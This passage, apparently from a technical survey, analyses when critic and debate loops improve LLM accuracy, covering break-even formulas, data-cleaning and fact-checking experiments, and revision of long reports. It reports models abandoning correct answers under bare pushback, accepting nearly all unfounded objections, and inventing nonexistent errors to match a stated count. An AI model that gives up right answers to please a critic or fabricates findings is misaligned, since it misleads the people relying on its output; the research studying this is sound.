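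A chemistry model did much worse under the same kind of pressure. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) found that when the model was told its answers were wrong, it abandoned 22% to 32% of the right ones and fixed only about 6% of the wrong ones. At those rates, telling the model that every answer is wrong raises accuracy only if fewer than about one in five answers are right to begin with.

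A low repair rate doesn't by itself lower accuracy, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) found in *Detection Without Correction* that when models changed an answer, the new one was wrong 53% to 94% of the time. In debates among copies of GPT-4.1 on AIME problems, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, but accuracy still rose from 36.7% to 45.2%.

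The rescue rate should also be compared with the results of simply trying again. In *Seq@K* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 attempted 30 tasks that a grader marked against a list of criteria. Independent new attempts met 37.2% of the criteria that the first attempt had failed, compared with 26.0% for attempts guided by a critic that couldn't see the list and 77.1% for attempts guided by a critic that could. These figures come from the best attempt at each task, so they are higher than a system would get if it had to choose an attempt without seeing the grades.

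### One accuracy figure for the critic

Parmar and colleagues at Meta proposed a version of the formula in June 2026 that they call the *debate benefit condition*. Debate between a generator and a critic helps when

p_c/(1 − p_c) × p_r > p_g/(1 − p_g)

Here p_g is the share of items that the generator already has right, p_c is the share that the critic judges correctly, and p_r, the repair probability, is the chance that the generator fixes an error the critic has correctly identified. The odds are a probability divided by its complement. For the loop to raise accuracy, the critic's odds of judging correctly, multiplied by p_r, must exceed the generator's odds of being right.

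The condition is a rearrangement of (1 − p_g)·p_c·p_r > p_g·(1 − p_c), which is the earlier formula with s = p_c, f = 1 − p_c and h = 1. It assumes that the critic is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs, so a critic that catches 80% of errors must also raise false alarms on 20% of right answers. Parmar and colleagues include the acceptance rate on both sides in their full derivation, but it cancels only if the generator accepts good and bad objections equally often.

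Real critics often differ widely in accuracy. When Kong and colleagues had models check mathematical proofs, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9% of the invalid proofs and 3.6% of the valid ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% and 21.1%. The table shows how much accuracy would change, in percentage points, if a loop used either model as its critic with those rates, the generator repaired half of the errors found, and every false alarm turned a right answer into a wrong one.

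| Critic | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7.7 | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +7.8 | −9.6 | −15.3 |

When initial accuracy is 50%, the two critics are equally useful, but at 90% the critic that finds more errors does much more harm. The assumption about false alarms is deliberately harsh, so the size of the losses is only illustrative.

A single accuracy figure can even give the wrong sign for the predicted change in accuracy. At a starting accuracy of 80%, Claude Opus 4.8 would judge 84.7% of the proofs correctly. Putting p_c = 0.847 into the condition predicts a loss of almost four percentage points, while using the separate rates predicts a gain of about one.

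Parmar and colleagues also use a shorter rule, that debate helps exactly when p_c is greater than p_g. This follows from the condition only if the generator repairs every error the critic finds (p_r = 1), because the repair term then disappears and comparing the odds is the same as comparing the probabilities. With p_g = 0.8 and p_r = 0.5, the critic's odds must exceed 8, so p_c must be above 0.89. With p_r = 0.2, their estimate for open-ended work such as writing a data-cleaning plan, p_c must be above 0.95.

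### Did the condition predict the results?

Parmar and colleagues report that the condition correctly predicted whether debate would help or hurt on all nine of their task types. Their table has ten rows, one of which showed no effect in either direction. They measured p_g for each task and assigned a rough value of p_r according to the kind of task. But in this table they rated p_c only as "high" or "low", so nobody can tell whether the inequality holds.

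However, one can calculate what p_c would have to be. The effect in the table below is Cohen's d, the difference debate made, measured in standard deviations.

| Task | p_g | Assigned p_r | p_c must exceed | Their label for p_c | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find faulty cells | 0.19 | 1.0 | 0.19 | high | +1.00 |
| Repair faulty cells | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.35 | high | +0.93 |
| Match records | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.98 | high | +0.20 |
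| Answer questions about errors | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0.82 | high | +0.05 |
| Locate one error | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.67 | high | 0.00 |
| Write a cleaning plan | 0.87 | 0.2 | 0.97 | low | −0.06 |
| Describe a table, several outputs | 0.54 | 0.2 | 0.85 | low | −0.07 |
| Match columns | 0.97 | 0.4 | 0.99 | low | −0.11 |
| Fill in missing values | 0.76 | 0.2 | 0.94 | low | −0.26 |
| Describe a table, one output | 0.92 | 0.2 | 0.98 | low | −0.42 |

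The two large gains came on tasks where even a poor critic would satisfy the condition, because the generator's initial answers were so poor. To satisfy it for matching records, the critic would have to be right more than 98% of the time, and the label "high" is too vague to show whether it was. Several of the other effects are too close to zero for their sign to mean much. The p_g values of 0.19 and 0.21 are F1 scores rather than shares of right answers.

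In a separate test of the shorter rule, Parmar and colleagues assign p_c a value for only two tasks, and neither value measures the critic's accuracy. For finding faulty cells, they use 0.685, the precision of the final output after the debate, which is part of the result the rule is supposed to predict. For cleaning plans, they use 0.481, the share of operations added during the debate that addressed a real problem in the data. That share leaves out how often the critic was right to accept something.

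Their best defence is a scoring guide that uses only the description of a task, so anyone could apply it before running an experiment. Its criteria are whether the task has several outputs, whether someone can check each one against the source table, and whether the range of possible answers is small. But they don't report having fixed the scores in advance, and they present the condition as an explanation of results they had already described, including the unexpected gain on repairing cells.

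The evidence from other research is weaker. Parmar and colleagues say that the condition produced no false positives in 19 published comparisons, but they list only ten, and the appendix doesn't contain the full table they refer to. None of the ten has a value for p_g, and p_c is again "high" or "low". In eight of them, they predict that debate helps, and it did. In the other two, they predict "hurts/neutral" and the result was "mixed", so the list has no clear case of harm.

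They also acknowledge that debate had no effect in some comparisons where they had predicted a benefit, and attribute this to a high p_g, but a condition that includes p_g should have predicted those cases correctly. Some of their labels look generous too. For example, they rate p_c as high for arithmetic because a computer can check each step, but the agents in the experiment by Du and colleagues had no calculator and only read each other's answers.

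The formula is still correct as arithmetic, and the results fit a looser rule that criticism helps most when the starting accuracy is low and the critic can look things up. But the results don't test the threshold. Testing it would require measuring the rates on one set of tasks and using them to predict the change in accuracy on another.

Reitich did this with generated arithmetic problems, where one model solved each problem again after reading a worked solution. Using separate rates for each of five difficulty levels, Reitich predicted the new accuracy to within 0.9 to 1.5 points on average when the solution came from the same model, and 2.7 to 5.1 when it came from another. The predictions were worse when the mix of problems changed. For one pair of models, a single set of rates for all levels was off by 0.8 points on the original mix but by an average of 7.1 points when all the problems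 came from one level. Separate rates for each level cut that error to 3.8 points. Rates from an easy test set may therefore give poor predictions for a harder one, even with the same model and instructions.

### Repeating the loop

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the same two rates give the accuracy after any number of rounds. Let P_con be the probability that a right answer is still right after a round, and P_cri the probability that a wrong answer has become right. These are 1 − k and c in the earlier notation. If P_t is the accuracy after round t, then

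P_t = P_con·P_{t−1} + P_cri·(1 − P_{t−1})

There is one accuracy at which rescues and damages cancel out, so that another round changes nothing:

P_upp = P_cri/(1 − P_con + P_cri)

Each round multiplies the distance from this point by α = P_con − P_cri, which gives

P_t = P_upp − α^t(P_upp − P_0)

With P_con = 0.95 and P_cri = 0.2, P_upp is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 and α is 0.75. A quarter of the remaining distance disappears in each round:

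| Round | Start at 0.6 | Start at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.856 |
| 3 | 0.716 | 0.842 |
| 5 | 0.753 | 0.824 |

P_upp equals Lee's break-even point, c/(c + k). Yang and colleagues call it an upper bound, which is accurate for a model that starts below it. If a model starts above it, more rounds lower its accuracy toward that level.

For a whole test set, they average the two probabilities, calling the average for right answers the *confidence level* and the average for wrong ones the *critique score*. Their earlier measurements on GSM8K show why a weaker model gained from review while a stronger one lost. Llama3-8B had a confidence level of 91.7% and a critique score of 44.9%, which put its ceiling at about 84%, well above its starting accuracy of 71.0%. GPT-4 Turbo's scores were 96.8% and 23.9%, which put its ceiling at about 88%, below its starting accuracy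 of 93.6%.

The wording of the request can move the ceiling from above the model's starting accuracy to below it. When Yang and colleagues used a prompt that pressed Llama3-8B to find errors, the two scores were 77.7% and 47.9%. This lowers the ceiling from 84% to 68%, so a model that would have improved gets worse instead. They later saw such a decline over several rounds when they asked the same model "Are you sure?" on this test.

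If the loop never changes a right answer to a wrong one, P_con is 1 and the ceiling is 100%, however small P_cri is. This is the case in experiments that use the known solutions to stop the loop from changing right answers.

### When the rates change between rounds

The formula holds only if P_con and P_cri stay the same from round to round. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the model saw only its latest answer, so its input didn't show which round it was in. They estimated the rates from one round and predicted the next five. The predicted curves closely followed the measured ones for eight older models, though not every model was tested on every test set. They tracked the rates from round to round only for Llama3-8B, where both stayed nearly constant. *MarkovScale* (2026), which uses the same mathematical model of repeated revision, also found the rates stable enough for prediction.

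The average rates can change even if each question's own rates stay constant. Suppose that, of 100 wrong answers, half have a 40% chance of being repaired in each round and the other half can't be repaired. The loop fixes 20 answers in the first round, or 20%. Only 30 of the remaining 80 are repairable, so it fixes 12 in the second round, or 15%, and the average keeps falling. A forecast based on the first round would therefore be too optimistic. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) avoids this error by assuming constant rates only within each question, but a developer would then have to estimate the rates for each question.

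Something like this may have happened with the DeepSeek model in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. It fixed about 20% of its errors in the first round and then made almost no further progress. At a constant 20% per round, it would have fixed about 49% after three rounds.

The rates can also change because the model sees more than its latest answer. *Contextual Drag* (2026) describes how wrong drafts in the context make a model more likely to produce similar errors. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate with each round of refinement, while a majority vote over independent answers kept improving. Constant rates with a low ceiling would also fit a steady fall, so the fall alone doesn't prove that the rates changed. But constant rates were plausible because the model was assumed to see only its latest answer, and that assumption fails when a loop keeps old drafts in view.

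With constant rates and α between 0 and 1, accuracy should move in one direction only. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), one model criticised another's reasoning over four rounds, and accuracy dropped at least once in nine of 11 configurations. Some of the drops are trivial. GPT-5.4 went from 87.9% to 94.4%, 93.9% and 94.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the third-round drop amounts to one question. Others are larger, such as a fall from 80% to 70% on AIME, but with 30 problems that is a difference of three answers.

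In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), the first correction brought most of the improvement for both Qwen models tested. When the system accepted every revision, Qwen3-4B kept improving through the third round, while Qwen3-8B peaked at the second and then declined slightly.

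## What happens when a generator accepts wrong criticism

A false alarm lowers accuracy only if the generator acts on it, and some generators act on almost any criticism. Parmar and colleagues studied the consequences in data cleaning, using over 6,000 combinations of task and experimental condition. Adding a critic helped a model find errors in a table but often worsened its plan for cleaning one.

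### Cleaning tables with a critic

Data cleaning means finding and fixing mistakes in a table before anyone analyses it, such as misspelled city names, dates in mixed formats or the same customer entered twice. Parmar and colleagues took their tasks from three collections:

- AutoDCWorkflow asks for a cleaning plan, a list of steps such as "split the name column" or "put all dates in one format". A typical table has 15 rows and eight columns.
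- MaTElDa contains government tables with planted errors, and the model has to mark the faulty cells.
- MMTU asks short questions. The model has to spot an error, fill in a missing value, decide whether two records describe the same thing, or match the columns of two differently organised tables.

The generator writes an answer, and the critic compares it with the table and returns a verdict of accept, reject or revise, with its evidence. The generator then revises, and this repeats for up to three rounds. No separate checker tests the critic's objections.

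In the table below, the score for plans is the share of steps that refer to an existing column, and the score for faulty cells is F1. The last column shows how many times more tokens a plan used with the critic than without it.

| Model | Plans, alone | Plans, with critic | Faulty cells, alone | Faulty cells, with critic | Token cost of plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.871 | 0.855 | 0.191 | 0.465 | 4.3× |
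| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.796 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.388 | 4.5× |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.912 | 0.785 | 0.150 | 0.226 | 5.1× |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.800 | 0.645 | 0.145 | 0.219 | 7.3× |

All four models got better at finding faulty cells, though Gemini's gain came mostly from better-formatted output. Their plans scored 1.6 to 15.5 points lower, but no drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, because each model wrote only 50 plans (20 for Gemini). In a later run on 84 tasks, Claude's plans scored 7.0 points lower, which was statistically significant.

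The score for plans covers only one kind of mistake. A step can name a real column and still do something pointless or harmful to it. Parmar and colleagues also ran Claude's plans and compared the resulting tables with the correct ones. The share of correct cells was practically the same with the critic (0.899) as without it (0.894). Their software skips steps it can't run, so a plan with more invalid steps can still produce an equally clean table. The critic also made Claude's results more extreme. Perfect plans rose from 22 to 28 out of 50, but two plans had no valid steps, compared with none without the critic.

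On the MMTU questions, the clearest loss was in filling in missing values. The debate changed seven of Claude's right answers to wrong ones and corrected one wrong answer, so its accuracy fell from 76% to 64%. With only 50 questions, this drop could be due to chance.

When Claude had to repair faulty cells instead of only marking them, the critic raised F1 from 0.206 to 0.467, so having to write something new doesn't explain the losses. A critic can compare each repaired cell with the rest of the table, but it is harder to look up whether a plan needs another step.

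### Why Claude's plans got worse

Parmar and colleagues use the term *critique-induced confusion* for cases in which a generator accepts a critic's unfounded objections. They examined transcripts from 50 tasks in which the critic had instructions to find errors and challenge every claim. This critic raised an average of 23.5 objections per task, compared with about three from critics with milder instructions. Claude, the generator, agreed with 95.3% of the stricter critic's objections, and 51.9% of the steps it added during the debate addressed no real problem in the data.

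The plans grew from an average of 10.3 steps to 13.3. They still covered about 79% of the columns that needed cleaning, but the share of targeted columns that needed it fell from 46.1% to 35.3%. Parmar and colleagues say that the generator also withdraws correct steps, but judging by these figures, adding unnecessary steps seems to have done more harm.

A model that agrees with criticism doesn't always change its answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had current models debate 50 opinion questions in a friendly, neutral or hostile tone. At least 70.7% of replies strongly agreed with the other side under friendly instructions, and at most 19.3% did under hostile ones. Yet in more than 90% of cases, the models ended with the answer they started with. The result may not carry over to factual work, because opinion questions have no right answer to converge on.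 But it is a good reason to count the changes a generator makes as well as how often it says it agrees.

### How one bad objection spreads

The steps of a plan often depend on each other. Suppose a table has a single column for city and state, and the generator proposes this plan:

1. Split the column into "City" and "State".
2. Correct the spelling of the entries in "City".
3. Replace the full names in "State" with two-letter codes.
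4. Delete rows that repeat the same name, city and state.

The critic wrongly objects that the table already has separate columns for city and state. If the generator accepts this and deletes the first step, the other three steps refer to columns that don't exist, so the whole plan fails. Parmar and colleagues estimate that a bad objection spoiled about 1.3 steps on average. Verdicts on faulty cells don't depend on each other, so a bad objection there usually affects only one cell.

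On tasks where Claude alone scored at least 0.95, the critic lowered the score by 6.3 points, and on tasks where Claude alone scored below 0.60, the critic raised it by 3.2 points. This is expected, since a good plan has more to damage and less to fix, but part of the pattern would appear even if the critic made random changes. A plan with a perfect score can't improve, and a plan that scored badly partly through bad luck will tend to do better on any second attempt. Sorting the tasks by their scores in a separate run would remove the effect of luck, but plans with perfect scores would still have no room to improve.

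### Does the critic's wording matter?

Parmar and colleagues tried six sets of instructions for the critic. The table shows the change from the single agent's score, in percentage points.

| Instructions to the critic | Cleaning plans | Missing values | Faulty cells | Questions about errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find errors and challenge every claim | −6.7 | −2.0 | +18.5 | −2.0 |
| Adversarial language removed | −7.4 | −3.0 | +21.9 | +1.0 |
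| Check the facts | −2.9 | −1.5 | +12.3 | +1.0 |
| Act as a collaborator | −2.8 | −1.5 | +27.2 | +4.0 |
| Work through a checklist | +1.2 | −10.5 | +12.6 | 0.0 |
| Minimal instructions | +1.1 | −6.5 | +22.6 | −16.0 |

The paper concludes that no wording fixes the confusion. Ten of the 12 results for plans and missing values are negative, which supports this conclusion, but none of the 12 is significant on its own. The ranking of the critics is also unreliable, because the three largest gains on faulty cells each come from only 20 tables. Removing the adversarial language didn't help the plans, so a hostile tone is probably not the main cause. The number of objections is a more likely cause, because the fact-checking and checklist critics raised far fewer and did less harm to the plans.

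One item on the checklist was to check whether a proposed value exists in the table. That can help a critic judge a cleaning plan, but when the task is to fill in a missing value, the right answer often isn't in the table. As a result, the critic rejected 66.3% of valid answers.

Telling a critic how many errors to expect can make it invent some. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 essay passages and sometimes gave them a false error count. When the stated count was two too high, the GPT and Claude models reported exactly that many errors in 93% to 100% of cases. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when Yang gave no count. When told there were six, it reported the same one and made up five more, including nonexistent spaces before punctuation. The stated count had little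 effect on the two Gemini models, but they consistently reported too few errors.

Parmar and colleagues also tested whether several independent answers could replace the critic. On faulty cells, a majority vote over five answers from Claude reached an F1 of 0.176, slightly below a single answer and far below the debate. The answers tended to miss the same cells, and the vote discarded correct findings that appeared in only one answer. Huang and colleagues found the opposite on grade-school mathematics, where a majority vote beat debate. The debate used 28,558 tokens per table and the five answers used only 12,519, but going from three answers to five brought no improvement, so a few more would probably not have closed the gap. Parmar and colleagues tested the vote only on faulty cells, so their result doesn't show whether it would improve cleaning plans.

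### Requiring evidence

To reduce unfounded objections, Parmar and colleagues let the critic write and run short programs on the data. In another version, they also told the generator to act only on objections that cite specific evidence from the data. The table shows the share of valid steps in Claude's cleaning plans.

| Version | Valid steps |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.814 |
| Single agent that checks its own plan with code | 0.801 |
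| Separate critic without code | 0.743 |
| Separate critic with code | 0.817 |
| Separate critic with code, generator acts only on cited evidence | 0.867 |

Letting the critic run code removed the loss but brought no real gain over the single agent. Adding the evidence rule raised the score 5.3 points above the single agent's, a significant improvement. For Qwen3, a critic that couldn't run code lowered the score from 0.907 to 0.793, while one that could run code raised it to 0.930. Parmar and colleagues didn't test the evidence rule on Qwen3 with a code-running critic.

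The comparison doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that a separate critic is essential, which rests on the single agent gaining nothing from the same tools. When both versions had code and neither had the evidence rule, the separate critic was ahead by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. The single agent never received the evidence rule, so it's unknown whether it would have gained too. The comparison also didn't test a text-only critic with the evidence rule. A smaller experiment did, and its best version scored 0.807 against 0.780 for a single agent, but with 50 tasks the difference wasn't significant. A full test would run all eight combinations of separate critic, code and evidence rule on the same tasks.

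The measure is also limited, because a simple program can check whether a column exists. Parmar and colleagues recommend adding such a check. They don't report how clean the tables were in this comparison, so the remedy may not improve the parts of a plan that need judgement.

The evidence rule lowered Claude's acceptance rate from 95.3% to 60.3%, but its effect on accuracy depends on which objections Claude rejected. Suppose a critic raises ten sound and ten unsound objections, and the generator accepts 12. If it chooses at random, it accepts about six of each, which reduces both the benefit and the harm without changing which is larger. If it accepts nine sound and three unsound objections, a debate that would have lowered accuracy can raise it instead. Parmar and colleagues believe that Claude became better at rejecting unsound objections, and the higher score supports that, but they don't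 report separate acceptance rates for sound and unsound objections.

Qwen3's results show the risk of looking only at the overall acceptance rate. It accepted about 60% of objections without any special rule, yet it lost 11.4 points with the text-only critic, more than Claude did in the same test. It apparently didn't reject enough of the bad objections.

Systems can also test revisions in ways that don't require evidence. *CriticGEC* (2026), a system for correcting Chinese grammar, writes several independent critiques of a sentence and has a model revise it separately for each critique. It keeps only the edits that appear in more than half of the revisions. *ReCrit* (2026) instead trains the generator to reanalyse the problem after a challenge and to change its answer only if the new analysis supports the change. Both approaches may still fail if the critic and generator make the same mistake,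 and a rule that requires evidence depends on the tools returning correct results.

### How easily models change a right answer

Claude's acceptance rate in the data-cleaning tests doesn't apply to every model, or even to every way of challenging one model. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then challenged every answer without giving a reason. The table shows how many answers were right.

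| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stable when asked if it was sure but abandoned 93 right answers when told it was wrong. GPT-5.2 reacted more strongly to the milder question and abandoned 72. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. But because the results varied with both the model and the wording, a developer who changes the generator or rewords the objections needs to measure again how often the generator accepts them.

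Objections that address the reasoning may do less damage than a bare challenge. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 changed 20% of its right answers when asked "Are you sure?" but 8% when it received a critique of its reasoning. That critique also included a statement that the earlier answer was incorrect, and without it the rate dropped to zero. The sample had only 20 right answers per model, but it is easy in any loop to have the critic point to the suspect step without saying that the answer is wrong.

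The apparent source of an objection also affects whether a model accepts it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong option. The models switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one in 10% to 28% of cases, and all four did so most often when the hint came from an "expert". A generator told that its critic is an expert reviewer may therefore accept more wrong objections.

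Training can make a generator more likely to accept wrong criticism. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, telling a chemistry model that its answers were wrong lowered its accuracy by 3.2 to 3.7 points at the first stage of training and by 8.7 to 9.2 points at the third. The model abandoned right answers most readily after preference optimisation, which trains a model towards preferred responses. Telling it that its answers were right raised accuracy by less than one point.

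Models can also abandon correct answers after seeing each other's answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of a small model debate difficult mathematics and academic questions for three rounds. Debate was no more accurate than having each copy review its own answer alone, and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In the worst case, 70% of the answers that had been right became wrong. However, each copy saw only about 140 tokens of another's reasoning, which may have cut off the part that would have settled the question.

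The overall loss can also be small. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of Qwen3-4B judged answers together. When they disagreed at first, debate led the correct one to change its verdict in 35% to 40% of cases. Accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 87.0%, because the debate ended immediately whenever all three agreed. Critics can also make the opposite mistake and endorse wrong answers. Those in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) did so more often than they invented objections to right ones. An evidence rule for the generator would not fix the errors such a critic misses.

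### Revising long texts

Revision can make a long report worse even when the criticism is correct. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI research agents on revising reports they had written. Each request for new content identified something the report lacked. The agents made the requested change in more than 90% of cases, but also damaged about 31% of the required points the report had already covered. When requests concerned only formatting, the agents damaged about 21% of those points.

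One likely cause is that some agents rewrite everything. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) notes that LangChain's Open Deep Research repeats its research and writes the report from scratch at every turn. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, this agent damaged nearly 39% of existing content after content requests, the most of any agent tested.

Having a separate model revise the draft helped with coverage. For OpenAI's agent, it cut the share of damaged points from 29.6% to 10.7%. But the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell 30 percentage points from the first draft, compared with 22 when the agent revised its own work. Giving several requests at once also reduced the damage, which is a reason to collect confirmed objections and send them together.

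Factual corrections carry a similar risk. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti et al., 2026) splits an answer into separate claims, looks for evidence on each one, and has a model correct the false claims and remove the unverified ones. It keeps the new version only if the share of supported claims has gone up. With Llama 3.3 70B, that share rose from 78% to 97% on a set of everyday questions. The same tool supplies both the feedback and the scores, so the scores probably overstate the system's performance.

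On a set of history answers that were already about 89% accurate or better, FactCorrector kept accuracy about the same or raised it slightly. The four competing methods lowered accuracy in 12 of 16 combinations of method and model.

Human evaluation of FactCorrector was less favourable. The 30 answers checked averaged 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 right ones. The system corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the right ones. That is about 1.6 claims corrected and 1.2 lost per answer. A lost claim may have been dropped rather than made false, which is usually better, but the share of supported claims doesn't measure how much true content was lost.

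Some correctors change text that has nothing wrong with it. In *CLFEC* (2026), a test of correcting professional Chinese writing, DeepSeek-V3.2 with one retrieval method made more than one edit per 100 characters in error-free passages. Instructions to stick to the evidence reduce such changes but don't stop them. When *Paper Pilot* (2026) tested such instructions on invented scientific paragraphs, the models added fewer unsupported claims but still deleted cautious wording, which made some findings sound more certain than the data allowed. A program that compares the original and corrected versions and rejects edits outside the disputed passages would prevent unneeded changes more reliably than another instruction.

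## What evidence the checker sees and how it uses it

A rule that demands evidence helps only if the checker finds the right source and reads it correctly. Such a checker searches for evidence, decides whether to search again, judges what the evidence shows, and often passes its verdict through fixed rules before releasing it. A mistake in any of these four steps can produce the same wrong answer, so a developer can't tell from the final accuracy which step to fix.

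### A correct source and a wrong verdict

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, recorded every stage of an automated fact-checker's work. One test claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours exactly those contributions. The judge, the model call that gives the verdict, marked the sentence as refuting the claim and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. A program then found no passage that the judge had marked as supporting the claim, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information". The final answer was wrong even though the search had found the evidence needed to refute the claim.

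The program was applying one of four *validation rules*:

- A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge marked the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- A verdict of "supported" also needs the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- If passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
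- If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks whether the sources establish who said what, and when.

The program changes any verdict that breaks a rule to "not enough information". This prevents unsupported verdicts but also discards information. In the Labor Day case, the judge had marked the passages correctly, and the program could have taken the verdict from those marks.

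### When one search finds everything

The study used 293 claims. FEVER supplied 100 claims based on Wikipedia, FEVER 2.0 supplied 93 that people had written to mislead fact-checking systems, and AVeriTeC supplied 100 real-world claims with evidence from the web. Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, judged the claims and controlled the searches.

Pavlíček and colleagues first gave the system small evidence stores containing only material that human annotators had linked to the claims. The two Wikipedia stores had 46 and 52 passages, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own store of one to ten question-answer pairs. The judge saw at most eight passages.

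The experiment compared a single search with four methods that could search again. A *gate* asks the model after each search whether the evidence is sufficient. A *ledger* starts with up to three questions and follows up on the ones still open. A *dependency controller* uses one answer in the next question. For example, it finds out who founded a company, then looks up where that person was born. An *agent* chooses its own searches and which passages to read. The table shows accuracy in percent.

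| Method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 81.0 | 74.2 | 65.0 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Gate | 81.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 2.1–2.5 |
| Ledger | 81.0 | 69.9 | 64.0 | 4.4–4.6 |
| Dependency controller | 67.0 | 51.6 | 45.0 | 7.9–9.8 |
| Agent | 80.0 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 4.3–7.2 |

The single search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so the other methods had almost nothing left to find. Most of the small differences are noise. With the gate and the ledger, 22 verdicts switched between right and wrong, but for 21 of them the judge had received the same request as after the single search. The dependency controller's loss is real, though it comes partly from replies in the wrong format, which counted as errors.

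The remaining mistakes came after the search. With a single search, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted, even though the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself gave that answer for 15 of those 33. For the other 18, it gave a different verdict, which the validation rules overturned.

Some of the judge's refusals reflect a strict standard of proof. It defensibly would not rule out that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film based on a passage that calls it science fiction. It also declined to refute four claims from satirical or fabricated news sites because the evidence didn't address the events in question. Clearer instructions about which inferences to accept might settle such cases, but another search would not.

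Ten of the 18 overturned verdicts had been right, and the rule about reporting words caused seven of these errors. It rejected a correct verdict on the claim that "35% of revenue goes to states" because the program classified "states" as a verb of speaking. Together, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 on AVeriTeC and barely changed it on the Wikipedia claims. Pavlíček and colleagues could detect this loss only because they had saved each verdict before and after validation, which any developer can easily do.

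### When the evidence is hard to find

They then tested the same claims against full collections, with 5.4 million Wikipedia pages for the two FEVER sets and nearly 73,000 archived web documents for AVeriTeC. The single search's accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC.

The system did about as well as before on the Wikipedia claims that the evidence could settle. The loss came from the 65 claims labeled "not enough information", of which it got 14 right, down from 49. For most of these claims, the small stores had nothing on the subject, so it was easy to see that evidence was missing. The full Wikipedia nearly always had something related, and the judge usually treated it as proving or disproving the claim. Nobody checked whether some of these verdicts were justified. But the same judge seems to have been too cautious when it had the decisive passage and too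 confident when it had only related ones.

On AVeriTeC, much of the evidence never reached the judge. Of the 99 claims with cited web pages, only 39 had all of those pages in the collection, and the single search returned all of them for just six.

More searching didn't recover the loss. The agent made eight to 11 model calls per claim and scored 66.0%, 51.6% and 42.0%, compared with 62.0%, 57.0% and 36.0% for the single search. In a rerun with less random variation, the gate gained one to four points. Pavlíček and colleagues then compared the agent with the single search on 714 new Wikipedia claims. The agent corrected 75 wrong verdicts but changed 86 right ones to wrong, so it finished 1.5 points behind, with a margin of error from 5.2 points behind to 2.1 ahead. After its longer searches, the final evidence it selected for the judge was complete for 233 of 488 claims, compared with 309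 for the single search.

Extra search rounds helped DARE far more, probably because its first search covers only facts directly linked to the claim.

The results on search may not apply to stronger models, which may plan better and choose better passages. The judging problems appear more general. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical evidence to ten judges with up to 122 billion parameters, all ten answered "not enough information" for some claims that had a definite label. The 9B model did so least often, on 17 of 215 such claims, and the 122B model did so on 28. Eight judges also produced contradictions like the one about Labor Day. However, none of the ten was a leading commercial model, and nobody had confirmed that the evidence was complete.

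Reports from people who use current systems are more encouraging. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes an AI loop that checked 82 photos from X overnight and cited sources for its findings. It identified one photo, supposedly taken in a shop in 2004, as fake, partly because the photo showed Xbox copies of a game that didn't come out for that console until June 2005. Caulfield calls the checks brilliant but says they still need human validation, and gives no error rate.

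### Debaters with different tools

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports clear gains from letting debating agents look things up. One debater searches a store of Wikipedia articles, the other searches the live web, and each retrieves three documents per round. After the first round, each debater reads the other's answer and can rewrite its search query. The debate ends early if the two agree and both answers score well on the share of their statements that the documents support and on how directly they address the claim. Otherwise, a judge decides after three rounds.

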